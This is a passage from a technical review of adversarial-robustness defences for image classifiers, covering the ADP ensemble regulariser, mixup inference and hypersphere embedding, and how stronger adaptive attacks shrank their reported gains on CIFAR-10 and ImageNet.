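where $F^k$ is the prediction of member k and K is the number of members. The volume term doesn't work without the entropy term. Because of the scaling, a member that gives "dog" a probability of 0.001 and the other wrong classes nothing contributes as much diversity as one that gives it 0.3. Cross-entropy is then free to push every member towards complete certainty, and Pang and colleagues proved that this is the optimum when α is zero.

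The entropy term keeps some probability on the wrong classes, much as label smoothing does by training towards a target below 100%. With L classes, the best probability p for the true class satisfies

$$\frac1p = \frac{\alpha}{K}\log\frac{p\,(L-1)}{1-p}$$

For the main CIFAR-10 setting, with three members, ten classes and α = 2, this gives p ≈ 0.59. In the ideal solution, each member splits the remaining 41% equally among three wrong classes, and no two members share a wrong class. These classes can differ from image to image, which is why the method is called adaptive. For example, a member might split the 41% among car, frog and ship for one dog picture, and among plane, truck and cat for another.

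Pang and colleagues reasoned that an attack would transfer less easily between members that favour different wrong classes. But the regulariser is computed only from predictions on unmodified training images, so it doesn't control how those predictions change when an attacker alters the pixels. Two members could rely on the same fragile patterns and differ only in how their last layers distribute the probability not given to the correct class. The centre loss had a similar limitation.

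### The reported gains

The main experiments used three ResNet-20 networks, with α = 2 and β = 0.5. On clean CIFAR-10 images, the individual networks' error rates rose from 8.3–8.7% to 9.3–9.9%, but the ensemble's error rate fell from 6.78% to 6.56%. Training took about 10% longer.

Pang and colleagues then ran white-box attacks on the whole ensemble. The table shows robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under three ten-step attacks. BIM is the basic iterative method, and MIM, which members of the same group had developed, adds momentum to it.

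| Attack | ε | Ordinary ensemble | Entropy term only | Full ADP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 0.01 | 23.4% | 43.2% | 48.4% |
| BIM | 0.01 | 18.5% | 44.0% | 46.6% |
| MIM | 0.01 | 23.8% | 49.6% | 52.1% |
| PGD | 0.02 | 6.6% | 26.8% | 30.4% |
| BIM | 0.02 | 6.1% | 28.2% | 31.0% |

An ε of 0.01 is about 2.6/255, less than a third of the usual budget. Under PGD at this ε, the entropy term added 19.8 of the 25 points without the volume term. Pang and colleagues pointed out that the entropy term also increases diversity indirectly, because it lets the members distribute their wrong-class probability differently. Their experiment therefore can't separate the effect of diversity from that of lower confidence.

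On CIFAR-100 the gain was smaller, from 11.7% to 18.3% under PGD at ε = 0.01. With 100 classes, the probability of each wrong class is tiny, which the researchers suspected caused numerical trouble in training. An ensemble of five improved from 37.4% to 44.2% on CIFAR-10, where the nine wrong classes can't be divided equally among the members.

They also combined ADP with adversarial training. Under PGD at ε = 0.02, accuracy was 32.8% with adversarial training alone and 36.2% with the combination. This adversarial training was weak, because half of each batch was clean images and the attack size varied at random between 0.01 and 0.05. When Yang and colleagues trained the same kind of ensemble only on adversarial examples at 8/255, its accuracy at ε = 0.02 was 59.2%, even though their test used 50 steps and five random starts. Its accuracy on clean images was only 77.2%.

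### Running the attack to the end

Tramèr and colleagues evaluated thirteen defences, including ADP and two other ensembles. Nothing in ADP's loss seemed likely to mask gradients, so they expected ordinary gradient attacks to work. The long list of attacks in the original ADP paper did not reassure them, because BIM, PGD and MIM are so similar that a defence that stops one will probably stop the others.

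They also found some of the numbers odd, including that ADP appeared more robust than adversarial training at ε = 0.02, by 30.4% to 27.8%. But this compares results from different attacks, PGD for ADP and BIM for adversarial training. Under PGD, adversarial training led by 32.8% to 30.4%. ADP did lead under BIM, by 31.0% to 27.8%, so their suspicion was still reasonable.

BIM also tended to do more damage than PGD, which is odd because the two attacks differ only in their starting point. The settings probably explain this. The original attacks took ten steps of size ε/10, so no pixel value could move by more than ε. That is just enough for BIM, which starts from the original image, to reach the edge of the allowed range. PGD starts from a random point, so a value that begins near one edge may have to move almost 2ε to reach the other. On many pixels, PGD would have run out of steps before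 getting there.

Tramèr and colleagues suspected that the attacks had not converged. They took the released ensemble and strengthened the attack in stages, keeping ε at 0.01:

| Attack | Accuracy left |
|---|---|
| PGD with the original settings | 48% |
| Step size three times larger | 26% |
| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| 250 steps, three attempts per image | 7% |
| Brendel–Bethge attack added | 5% |
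| Brendel–Bethge attack repeated on the remaining images | 0% |

Running PGD for more than 250 steps made no further difference. Unlike PGD, the Brendel–Bethge attack starts from a heavily altered image that the ensemble already misclassifies, then follows the decision boundary back towards the original until the change is small enough. It found adversarial examples for the images on which PGD had failed.

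This failure was simpler than that of the centre loss, where the attacker needed a different objective. Here, changing only the step size removed almost half of the reported accuracy. A plot of accuracy against the number of steps would have exposed the problem before publication.

Yang and colleagues tested an ADP ensemble of eight networks at ε = 0.02 and measured 4.9% accuracy under white-box PGD, but only 0.4% under attacks transferred from other networks. They took this as a sign that ADP might mask gradients after all, because the attack with less information did more damage, as with the adversarially trained centre loss.

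The other two ensembles that Tramèr and colleagues examined did little better. The members of one learned different two-way groupings of the classes, so that their combined outputs formed an error-correcting code. That ensemble's accuracy at ε = 0.031 fell from a reported 57% to under 5%. The other ensemble consisted of networks with different numerical precision, and its accuracy fell to 1.5%.

The Tsinghua group had already published evidence in favour of adversarial training. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2019), which Pang and Zhu co-wrote, tested 16 models with 15 attacks. ADP was one of the eight CIFAR-10 models. The study concluded that the adversarially trained models were still the most robust.

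### Transfer, inside and outside the ensemble

ADP could still have helped against attackers who cannot see the weights and must rely on transfer. Pang and colleagues attacked each member separately at ε = 0.05 and reported that the resulting images fooled the other members less often than in an ordinary ensemble. Yang and colleagues ran a similar test at ε = 0.03, using 50-step PGD and 1,000 images that every member classified correctly. Between 60% and 70% of the successful attacks on one ADP member also fooled another.

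Mahmood, van Dijk and Gurevin (2020), in *Beware the Black-Box*, tested ADP against black-box attacks on CIFAR-10. The attacker trains a substitute network, makes adversarial examples against it with MIM and submits them to the defended model. When the attacker trained the substitute on the ordinary labels, without querying the defence, the ADP ensemble classified 38.5% of the altered images correctly and a single undefended network 38.4%. A stronger attacker had all the training images and labelled them by querying the defence, so the substitute learned to imitate it. Against this attacker, ADP's accuracy was 14.7% and the undefended network's was 25.9%.

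ADP was worse than no defence in that second test, even though its clean accuracy was 1.5 points higher. Mahmood and colleagues could not adequately explain this. On Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small greyscale pictures of clothing, ADP did about as well as no defence.

### What later ensembles changed

Later methods kept the aim of stopping transfer but mostly dropped ADP's measure of diversity. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Ensembles with Diversity Training* (Kariyappa and Qureshi, 2019), which appeared in the same month as ADP, compares the members' gradients instead of their predictions. If two members' losses rise in the same direction, the same change to an image can increase both. The paper's gradient alignment loss (GAL) therefore penalises the cosine similarity between the members' gradients with respect to the image. The paper claims robustness only against transferred attacks.

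DVERGE measures shared weaknesses more directly. Given photographs of a ship and a cat, the method alters the ship slightly until one member's internal features for it resemble that member's features for the cat. It then trains the other members to label the altered picture "ship". Each member learns to resist changes that mislead the others, although it can still have weaknesses of its own.

Yang and colleagues compared these methods on ensembles of three ResNet-20s on CIFAR-10. For the transfer column, they attacked separate ordinary ensembles to make 30 altered versions of each image, and counted the image as correct only if the defence classified all 30 versions correctly.

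| Training method | Clean accuracy | Transfer attacks, ε = 0.03 | White-box PGD-50, ε = 0.01 | White-box PGD-50, ε = 0.03 | Training time (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.9% | 0% | 1.1% | 0% | 1.0 |
| ADP | 92.8% | 0% | 9.3% | 0% | 2.0 |
| GAL | 88.3% | 39.8% | 9.3% | 0% | 7.5 |
| DVERGE | 91.3% | 51.0% | 37.4% | 2.2% | 10.5 |
| Adversarial training | 77.2% | 73.2% | 69.1% | 48.2% | 11.5 |

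ADP took little compute, but it gave no protection against transferred attacks at ε = 0.03. DVERGE gave substantial protection against them and kept most of the clean accuracy, but took nearly as much compute as adversarial training. Only adversarial training protected against white-box attacks at the usual perturbation budget. Adding DVERGE to adversarial training raised clean accuracy to 81.4% but lowered white-box accuracy at ε = 0.03 to 44.1%. Yang and colleagues attributed this to limited capacity, since a small network that learns more fragile features has less room for robust ones.

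*TRS* (2021) kept the idea of diverse gradients and added a term that makes each member smoother. The following year, *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022) found that no individual member of the ADP, DVERGE or TRS ensembles it tested was robust. Attacks on one member often failed on the others, even with ADP. This seems to conflict with the 60% to 70% transfer that Yang and colleagues measured, even though both studies used the ADP models they had released. The strength of the attacks may explain the difference.

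By 2023, some researchers were combining diversity with other defences. *Adversarial robustness in deep neural networks based on variable attributes* describes an ensemble that also selects attributes of its members at random, so the attacker faces a changing target. *Generating Adversarial Examples with Task Oriented Multi-Objective Optimization* (2023) applies adversarial training to the whole ensemble, using examples designed to fool every member as well as their average. Attacks transferred less between members than they did after adversarial training with ordinary PGD.

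## Mixing the input with other images at test time

The group also proposed changing how a trained network classifies images, without modifying the network itself. In *Mixup Inference*, presented at ICLR 2020, Pang, Xu and Zhu (2019) blended each input image with randomly chosen clean images, classified the blends and averaged the predictions. On CIFAR-10, this appeared to raise the robust accuracy of an adversarially trained network from 42.5% to 63.3%. Tramèr and colleagues later attacked the full procedure, including the blending, and measured a robust accuracy of 43.9%.

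### From mixup training to mixup inference

Mixup is an existing method that trains a network on blends of two images, with their labels blended in the same proportions. For example, a picture that is 70% cat and 30% truck gets the label "0.7 cat, 0.3 truck". This makes the network's predictions change roughly linearly as one image fades into another. Mixup needs much less computation than adversarial training and keeps clean accuracy high, but it gives almost no protection against white-box attacks.

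Pang and colleagues thought the linearity could do more at test time. An adversarial change exploits the network's behaviour very close to one image, whereas mixup shapes its behaviour across the long distances between images. Moving the input far towards another photograph should therefore disrupt the attack, while a predictable share of the original's identity survives. For an input x and a sampled clean image $x_s$, the blend is

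$$\tilde x = \lambda x + (1-\lambda)x_s$$

If the input is a clean image $x_0$ plus an attacker's change δ, this becomes

$$\tilde x = \big[\lambda x_0 + (1-\lambda)x_s\big] + \lambda\delta$$

Mixing multiplies the attacker's change to each pixel by λ. With λ = 0.5 and ε = 8/255, the attack can shift a pixel value in the blend by at most 4/255. For example, if the attacker raises a pixel value from 100 to 108 and the sampled photograph has 200 at that spot, the blend has 154 there instead of 150. The remaining change also acts on a different picture from the one the attacker worked on, an effect the paper calls input transfer.

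However, the original photograph fades by the same factor as the attack, so their relative sizes stay the same. Shrinking the attack helps only if the network's response to it shrinks by more than that factor.

### When averaging should help

The method has two variants. MI-PL ("predicted label") samples the clean images from the class that the network predicts for the input. MI-OL ("other labels") samples them evenly from all the other classes.

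To compare them, Pang and colleagues split the network's prediction into a perfectly linear part, which gives the right answer on clean images and their blends, and an extra part caused by the attack. Suppose an attack on a cat photograph makes the network output 0.9 for dog and 0.1 for cat. The attack has added 0.9 to dog and taken 0.9 from cat. With ten classes and λ = 0.5, their formulas give these average predictions, depending on how much of that effect survives the blending:

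| Share of the attack's effect that survives | MI-PL: cat | MI-PL: dog | MI-OL: cat | MI-OL: dog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0 |
| A quarter | 0.28 | 0.73 | 0.33 | 0.23 |
| Half | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.11 | 0.45 |

MI-PL blends the attacked cat image with real dog images, which adds probability to the wrong answer. At this λ, the right answer can at best tie with the wrong one. MI-OL never samples dogs, and the cats it occasionally samples help, so it recovers the right answer when a quarter of the attack's effect remains. It fails when half remains, as happens if the network responds to the attack in proportion to its size.

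According to the paper, blending improves robustness when it raises the probability of the true class and lowers that of the wrong one. For MI-PL, blending must reduce both the attack's boost to the wrong class and its penalty on the true class by more than 1 − λ. For MI-OL, any reduction in the boost is enough, but the penalty must fall by more than (1 − λ)(L − 2)/(L − 1), where L is the number of classes. This threshold is 0.44 in the example. Blending can improve robustness in this sense without correcting the prediction. In the bottom row of the table, MI-OL raises cat from 0.10 to 0.11 and lowers dog from 0.90 to 0.45, but the network still predicts "dog".

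MI-OL lowers the ideal probability of the right class on clean images from 1 to λ. MI-PL ideally leaves clean predictions unchanged, so a large drop in confidence after blending suggests an attack, and MI-PL can serve as a detector. A combined version applies MI-OL to the images that MI-PL flags and returns the ordinary prediction for the rest.

Pang and colleagues checked the condition on 100 CIFAR-10 images attacked with ten-step PGD, and both variants met it. However, the calculation takes the effect of δ on the blended images as given, and an attacker who knows about the blending can look for a δ that works on them.

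### Results against an attacker who ignores the defence

Most of the paper's experiments use "oblivious" attacks, which target the network without the blending. The table shows results for a ResNet-50 on 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images at ε = 8/255, with predictions averaged over 30 random draws. Interpolated adversarial training combines adversarial training with mixup.

| Training | Change at test time | Clean accuracy | Untargeted PGD-200 | Targeted PGD-200 |
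|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | MI-OL | 81.6% | 6.1% | 23.2% |
| Mixup | None | 93.8% | 3.1% | ≤1% |
| Mixup | MI-OL | 83.9% | 18.3% | 50.8% |
| Mixup | Combined version | 82.9% | 30.7% | 49.4% |
| Mixup | Random cropping | 83.3% | 28.3% | 48.9% |
| Interpolated adversarial | None | 89.7% | 42.5% | 61.9% |
| Interpolated adversarial | Gaussian noise | 84.7% | 53.5% | 69.0% |
| Interpolated adversarial | Random cropping | 83.9% | 60.3% | 71.6% |
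| Interpolated adversarial | MI-OL | 84.2% | 63.3% | 74.5% |

MI-OL helped an ordinary network much less than it helped one trained with mixup, which supports the claim that linearity matters. But random cropping, which has nothing to do with linearity, came within three points of MI-OL on the adversarially trained network. On CIFAR-100, MI-OL raised an adversarially trained network from 24.0% to 42.5%, and random padding raised it to 41.3%. Most of the measured gain seems to come from altering the image in ways the attack was not designed to handle.

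That should have been a warning, because random resizing and padding had already failed. Its proposers had tested it with attacks on a small set of fixed patterns and dismissed a larger attack as "computationally impossible". In 2018, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* reported getting past it with expectation over transformation (EOT), which averages the gradient over many random draws r of the defence:

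$$\nabla_x \mathbb{E}_r[f_r(x)] \approx \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \nabla_x f_{r_i}(x)$$

Pang and colleagues cited that work and tried their own adaptive attack. The adversarially trained network with MI-OL was roughly 57% accurate under it.

### Attacking the blend

Tramèr and colleagues were suspicious because 57% was close to the oblivious result, and an attack that takes a defence into account should normally do much better than one that ignores it. The paper also described its adaptive attack in two ways. The appendix describes an EOT attack, which averages the gradient over many blends at each step. The main text describes averaging finished perturbations, which is what the released code did.

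Averaging finished perturbations makes a poor attack. If half of them raise a pixel value by 8 and the other half lower it by 8, the average doesn't change the pixel, and its perturbation budget goes unused. Averaging the gradients first and then taking the sign still moves the pixel by a full step, in whichever direction helps the attack more across the blends.

Tramèr and colleagues put the mixing step inside the attack. They computed gradients through the complete procedure, using as many blends as the defence itself uses and fresh clean images at every step. They ran PGD for 50 steps of size 1/255 on MI-OL, the variant that its developers had recommended testing:

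| Interpolated adversarial training on CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| Without mixup inference | 42.5% |
| With MI-OL, oblivious attack | 63.4% |
| With MI-OL, original adaptive attack | about 57% |
| With MI-OL, attack on the whole procedure | 43.9% |

They thought more steps or repetitions would lower the last figure further, but did not run them because of the computation required. The remaining 1.4 points are therefore weak evidence of any benefit. The robustness that survives comes from adversarial training, while the blending lowers clean accuracy by 5.5 points and requires dozens of network evaluations per image. They did not attack the network trained with mixup alone, but it had only 3.1% to begin with, so there is little reason to expect much from it.

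### Later defences that randomise or average

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) recommends a simple check for randomised defences. The tester fixes the randomness, confirms that the attack now succeeds, and then gradually restores the randomness. Many later proposals still overstated their results.

Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, re-tested nine defences that run an optimisation while classifying, three of which also use randomness. None clearly improved on a network that was already robust. One defence, which uses additional images as mixup inference does, had a reported accuracy under attack of 63.83% on CIFAR-10. They measured 58.4% with the defence and 59.4% for the same network without it, and the defence made classification about 400 times slower. Another defence adds noise to ten copies of the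 image, cleans each copy with a generative model and averages the predictions. Its reported accuracy under attack was 69.71%, but they measured 33.7%. That is better than the undefended network's 0%, but adversarial training does better still.

Standard tests can overestimate a defence's robustness. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2024) examined a method that classifies noisy copies of an image at several resolutions and combines predictions from several layers. Under AutoAttack, the defence kept 61.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The researchers also attacked a version that combines the predictions more simply, averaging gradients over the noise. When they transferred the resulting adversarial images to the original defence, its accuracy fell to about 11%.

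Randomness and averaging are separate parts of a defence, and the evidence for averaging is stronger. Randomized smoothing trains a classifier on noisy images and takes a vote over many noisy copies at test time, which gives a probabilistic guarantee of robustness. In *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) replaced the random noise with the same fixed noise for every image. With about five or more copies, robust accuracy under PGD was the same, so the benefit came from the vote. They also point out that a random defence is weaker against an attacker who can resubmit the same image. A defence that classifies an attacked image correctly 95% of the time has only a 36% chance of doing so 20 times in a row.

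Diffusion purification adds noise to the image and has a diffusion model remove it before classification. The original work reported 71.29% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, but *ADBM* (2024) measured 45.83% using full gradients and many EOT samples. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) attributes the robustness mainly to randomness, based on tests in which the attacker knows the random draws. Liu and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, ran a similar test on their own version. Accuracy was 71.9% under PGD and 59.3% with EOT, but 23.7% when the attack and the defence used the same fixed noise. They count only the last figure as genuine robustness and attribute the rest to gradient masking.

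Lucas and colleagues had reached nearly the opposite conclusion about purification, because their fixed-noise version kept 67% of the 88% they measured for the random-noise version. Their attack was probably weaker. Whether the part lost by fixing the noise counts as robustness depends on the attacker. An attacker with a single attempt cannot know the noise in advance, so randomness protects the model, but it protects much less against an attacker who can keep trying.

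The same pattern appears with CLIP, a model that classifies images by matching them to text descriptions. *ATAC* (2025) compares altered copies of an image to estimate which way an attack has pushed its features, then pushes them back. Its average robust accuracy on six datasets was 76.67% under an oblivious attack and 7.21% under the stronger of the paper's two adaptive attacks. In a separate test, raising the attacker's budget from 4/255 to 127.5/255 increased the defence's accuracy, because a bigger push was easier to detect and reverse.

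Jang, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *T-VSS*, corrected CLIP's features using 64 random views of each image. With a ViT-B/16 version of CLIP on a dataset of flower photographs, robust accuracy was 45.1% under AutoAttack but 4.0% under an EOT attack on the full defence. With an older CLIP network and a quarter of the attack budget, accuracy under EOT was 40.1%. Their main results still use oblivious attacks, as is usual for these defences. *Beyond False Stability* (2026) defends this practice as realistic because an attacker may have the public CLIP model without knowing what protects it. That is reasonable for one kind of attacker, but the results cannot be compared with white-box figures for adversarial training.

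## Hypersphere embedding inside adversarial training

The group next proposed keeping adversarial training but changing the network's last layer. In *Boosting Adversarial Training with Hypersphere Embedding*, Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020) scaled the feature vector and every class's weight vector to length 1, so the network classifies an image only by the angles between them. On CIFAR-10, this raised robust accuracy under PGD-20 by more than five points with almost no extra computation. However, the change weakened PGD as an attack. When Pang and colleagues corrected for this in one of their tests, about one point of the gain remained.

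### Three operations from face recognition

In an ordinary classifier, the logit of class $l$ is the product of the feature vector $z$ and the class's weight vector $W_l$, plus a constant called the bias. The product depends on two lengths and an angle:

$$W_l^\top z = \|W_l\|\,\|z\|\cos\theta_l$$

Feature normalisation divides $z$ by its length, and weight normalisation does the same to each $W_l$. Without a bias term, the logit is then $\cos\theta_l$, a number between −1 and 1. The normalised vectors all lie on a sphere of radius 1, which gives the method its name. The class weights are learned, unlike the preset centres of the Max-Mahalanobis losses.

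The third operation, the angular margin, applies only during training. The loss for an image of class $y$ is

$$-\log\frac{e^{s(\cos\theta_y-m)}}{e^{s(\cos\theta_y-m)}+\sum_{l\neq y}e^{s\cos\theta_l}}$$

with a scale s = 15 and a margin m = 0.2 on CIFAR-10. The margin handicaps the true class, so the network has to bring the features closer to the true class's weight vector than a correct prediction requires. At test time the network leaves out both s and m and picks the class with the largest cosine.

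These losses come from face recognition, where researchers wanted features that cluster tightly for each person and lie far apart for different people. *Improving Adversarial Robustness with Hypersphere Embedding and Angular-Based Regularizations* (Fakorede, Nirala and colleagues, 2023) traces the formula to the face-recognition loss CosFace. A related loss, ArcFace, adds the margin to the angle instead of subtracting it from the cosine. Margins tend to be larger in face recognition. For example, *Boosting Unconstrained Face Recognition with Targeted Style Adversary* (2024) uses 0.35 for CosFace and 0.5 for ArcFace. Pang and colleagues acknowledged that the mechanism was not new and presented their contribution as an analysis of why it suits adversarial training.

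### The case for using only the angle

With two classes, the network compares two logits, and their difference is

$$(W_0-W_1)^\top z = \|W_0-W_1\|\,\|z\|\cos\theta$$

where θ is now the angle between $z$ and $W_0-W_1$. The sign of this number decides the class. Lengths are positive, so doubling the length of the features makes the network more confident but cannot change its answer. Only the angle can.

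An attacker who follows the gradient can nevertheless waste effort on the length, because the gradient has two parts:

$$\nabla_x\big(\|z\|\cos\theta\big) = \cos\theta\,\nabla_x\|z\| + \|z\|\,\nabla_x\cos\theta$$

One part of the attack's gradient changes the length of the feature vector, and the other turns the vector towards the decision boundary. PGD uses only the gradient's sign, so wherever the first part outweighs the second, a pixel value can move the wrong way. Normalising the features removes the first part, so each attack step should do more damage, and training should use stronger adversarial examples for the same computation.

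Pang and colleagues tested this on an ordinarily trained WRN-34-10. A single PGD step left 67.1% of images correctly classified, or 62.9% when the attack used normalised features. Two steps left 50.4% and 33.8%, respectively. But normalising also shrinks the logits, which by itself makes PGD stronger against an overconfident network, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the better direction.

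A similar argument applies to learning. Without normalisation, the network can lower its loss on easy images by lengthening their features, which does nothing for the hard ones. With the length fixed, an easy image soon contributes little, because the cosine flattens as the angle approaches zero. Harder images, including most adversarial examples, then dominate the updates. Pang and colleagues measured larger gradients on adversarial examples, relative to clean ones, in networks with hypersphere embedding. However, a reviewer pointed out that concentrating on hard images may not always help, since some are hard even for people to recognise.

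Weight normalisation addresses an imbalance between classes. An untargeted attack on a dog photograph more often produces "cat" than "plane", so some mistakes occur far more often than others during training, and the weight vectors of different classes grow unevenly. Normalisation fixes the lengths of these vectors, so the network has to separate the classes by direction.

A drawback of the cosine is that it gives the strongest adversarial examples less weight than those near the decision boundary. It changes fastest at 90°, which is the boundary in the two-class case, and more slowly beyond it. When Pang and colleagues replaced the cosine with the negative angle, the PGD-20 accuracy of PGD-AT with the embedding rose by another 0.5 points, but that of TRADES fell slightly.

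### The gains under PGD

The main experiments used WRN-34-10 networks trained on CIFAR-10 with ten-step PGD, with and without hypersphere embedding (HE). The training methods included PGD-AT, TRADES and adversarial logit pairing (ALP), which trains on clean and attacked images and penalises differences between their logits. The "feature attack" in the table targets the network's internal features.

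| Training | Clean accuracy | PGD-20 | PGD-500 | Feature attack | FAB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT | 86.75% | 53.97% | 51.63% | 52.38% | 51.23% |
| PGD-AT + HE | 86.19% | 59.36% | 57.59% | 52.88% | 54.45% |
| ALP | 87.18% | 52.29% | 50.13% | 49.55% | 50.54% |
| ALP + HE | 89.91% | 57.69% | 51.78% | 48.64% | 51.86% |
| TRADES | 84.62% | 56.48% | 54.84% | 55.09% | 53.58% |
| TRADES + HE | 84.88% | 62.02% | 60.75% | 58.13% | 53.50% |

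All three methods gained between 5.4 and 5.5 points under PGD-20, but TRADES gained nothing under FAB. Under the most damaging attack for each network, PGD-AT improved by 1.7 points, while ALP lost 0.9 and TRADES lost 0.1.

The ablation, also under PGD-20, shows which operations mattered for PGD-AT:

| Operations added to PGD-AT | Clean accuracy | PGD-20 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.75% | 53.97% |
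| Feature normalisation | 86.43% | 54.46% |
| Weight normalisation | 87.28% | 53.93% |
| Both | 86.20% | 58.95% |
| Both, with the margin | 86.19% | 59.36% |

Either normalisation alone had almost no effect, but using both added five points. The margin mattered more for TRADES, where it raised PGD-20 accuracy from 60.35% to 62.02%. Accuracy was sensitive to the margin and scale settings. A margin of 0.5 lowered TRADES's PGD-20 accuracy to 56.27% and its clean accuracy to 74.71%, and raising the scale from 15 to 20 lowered PGD-20 accuracy by more than four points.

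On ImageNet, at ε = 4/255, Pang and colleagues used "free" adversarial training, which saves computation by using each gradient calculation to update both the attack and the network. Adding hypersphere embedding raised a ResNet-50's accuracy under PGD-50 from 31.4% to 39.9%, and that of three larger networks by 6.7 to 8.1 points. Clean accuracy rose slightly on all four. On CIFAR-10, adding it to a very fast single-step method raised accuracy under PGD-50 from 46.4% to 52.6% and increased training time only from 11.4 to 11.5 minutes.

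### How the scale changes an attack

In the reviews that NeurIPS (2020) published with the paper, one reviewer warned that "manipulating the logits could be dangerous", because dividing the last layer's weights by a large constant can greatly raise accuracy under PGD without making the network more robust. The reviewer also considered the improvement under the strongest attack marginal.

Large logits can make the cross-entropy gradient vanish, as in the centre-loss defence. Hypersphere embedding has the opposite problem. Its training loss multiplies the cosines by 15, but in the paper's formulas the network's output does not, and standard PGD attacks that output. The attacker's gradient is

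$$s\sum_{l\neq y}p_l\,\nabla_x(\cos\theta_l-\cos\theta_y)$$

Each term pushes the features away from the true class and towards one wrong class, with a weight equal to that wrong class's probability $p_l$. PGD keeps only the sign of the total, so its step depends on the relative weights of the wrong classes.

Take ten classes and an image whose features have a cosine of 0.7 with the true class, 0.3 with the nearest wrong class and 0 with the other eight:

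| Scale s | True class | Nearest wrong class | Each other class | Share of the attack's weight on the nearest wrong class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17.7% | 11.9% | 8.8% | 14% |
| 5 | 72.6% | 9.8% | 2.2% | 36% |
| 15 | 99.7% | 0.25% | 0.003% | 92% |
| 300 | 100% | 0 after rounding | 0 after rounding | No gradient |

The predicted class is the same in every row. At s = 1, the attack pushes towards all nine wrong classes almost equally, although it only needs the model to predict one of them. At s = 15, it concentrates on the easiest wrong class. At s = 300, the wrong-class probabilities round to zero in single-precision arithmetic and the attack stops working.

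Pang and colleagues' derivation assumes that one wrong class has a much higher probability than the others. An unscaled output does not allow this, because cosines differ by at most 2, so no probability can be more than $e^2$, or about 7.4, times another. With ten classes, even a perfect match with the true class gives a probability of at most 45%. With ImageNet's 1,000 classes, the limit is 0.7%, and the attack's weight is spread over 999 wrong classes. If the ImageNet tests also used the unscaled output, their large gains are the least reliable in the paper.

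To check for gradient masking, Pang and colleagues attacked the training loss itself, with s and m included. They reported this test only for PGD-AT:

| Attack on CIFAR-10 | PGD-AT | PGD-AT + HE, standard attack | PGD-AT + HE, attack on the training loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 steps | 53.97% | 59.36% | 55.25% |
| 500 steps | 51.63% | 57.59% | 52.54% |

The gain shrank from 5.4 to 1.3 points at 20 steps and from 6.0 to 0.9 points at 500 steps. The difference comes from the scale. The margin multiplies all wrong-class probabilities by the same factor, which leaves the sign of the gradient unchanged.

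The ablation fits this explanation too. If only the features are normalised, large weights can still produce large logits, and if only the weights are normalised, large features can. The logits stay between −1 and 1 only when both are normalised, and accuracy under PGD jumped only in that case. Combining the two may still have a real benefit, but the PGD-20 results cannot establish one.

Attacks that do not depend on the scale also found smaller gains. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019), which introduced FAB, proves that multiplying the logits by a positive constant does not change the attack's result. Pang and colleagues also ran SPSA on the difference between two logits instead of the cross-entropy loss. After 80 iterations, hypersphere embedding improved accuracy by 0.3 points for PGD-AT and TRADES and reduced it by 1.3 points for ALP.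 SPSA was a weak attack here, leaving about 65% of the images correctly classified, but the results show no sign of a five-point improvement.

Rescaling the logits during an attack is also an easy way to check other defences. *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* (2021) multiplied them by ten to strengthen PGD against a defence that gives different training images different weights. This check does not replace a full test. In *One-vs-the-Rest Loss to Focus on Important Samples in Adversarial Training* (2022), AutoAttack was more effective than rescaled PGD against the paper's proposed defence.

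### How much of the gain survives

After the reviewers' comments, Pang and colleagues reported that PGD-AT with hypersphere embedding reached 53.16% accuracy under AutoAttack on a WRN-34-10 and 53.74% on the larger WRN-34-20. The WRN-34-20 result was a record for models without extra data, but they gave no AutoAttack result for a matching network without the embedding. On RobustBench, the WRN-34-20 model scores 0.3 points higher than Rice and colleagues' early-stopped model and 0.7 points lower than the Tsinghua group's later retuned baseline, both of which use the same architecture.

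Schwinn, Raab and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Misclassifications of Robust Neural Networks to Enhance Adversarial Attacks*, tested the released model as one of 19 published defences. They found that its logits were close to zero and that its most confident prediction had a probability below 51%, whereas most of the other models reached nearly 100%. Their attack, Jitter, rescales the logits to a fixed range and adds noise to the output so that it explores more wrong classes. All the figures below come from the same automatic version of PGD, with 100 steps and different losses:

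| Model | Cross-entropy | Difference of two logits | Jitter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pang and colleagues, HE | 61.62% | 55.44% | 54.48% |
| Rice and colleagues, early stopping | 56.89% | 55.36% | 54.36% |

Under cross-entropy, hypersphere embedding led by 4.7 points. Under either of the other losses, it led by 0.1.

Two other groups compared training with and without the embedding more directly: Fakorede and colleagues, and Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) in *Scale-Invariant Adversarial Attack for Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Defenses*.

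| Comparison | Training | Change under PGD-20 | AutoAttack, without HE | AutoAttack, with HE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fakorede and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | PGD-AT | +3.4 | 51.80% | 51.65% |
| | TRADES | +4.9 | 53.06% | 52.11% |
| Same, CIFAR-100 | PGD-AT | +2.9 | 23.89% | 23.55% |
| | TRADES | +2.8 | 24.65% | 24.10% |
| Xu and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | TRADES | +6.2 | 50.06% | 49.86% |
| Same, SVHN | TRADES | +6.0 | 50.82% | 51.90% |
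| Same, CIFAR-100 | TRADES | +0.3 | 25.04% | 23.93% |

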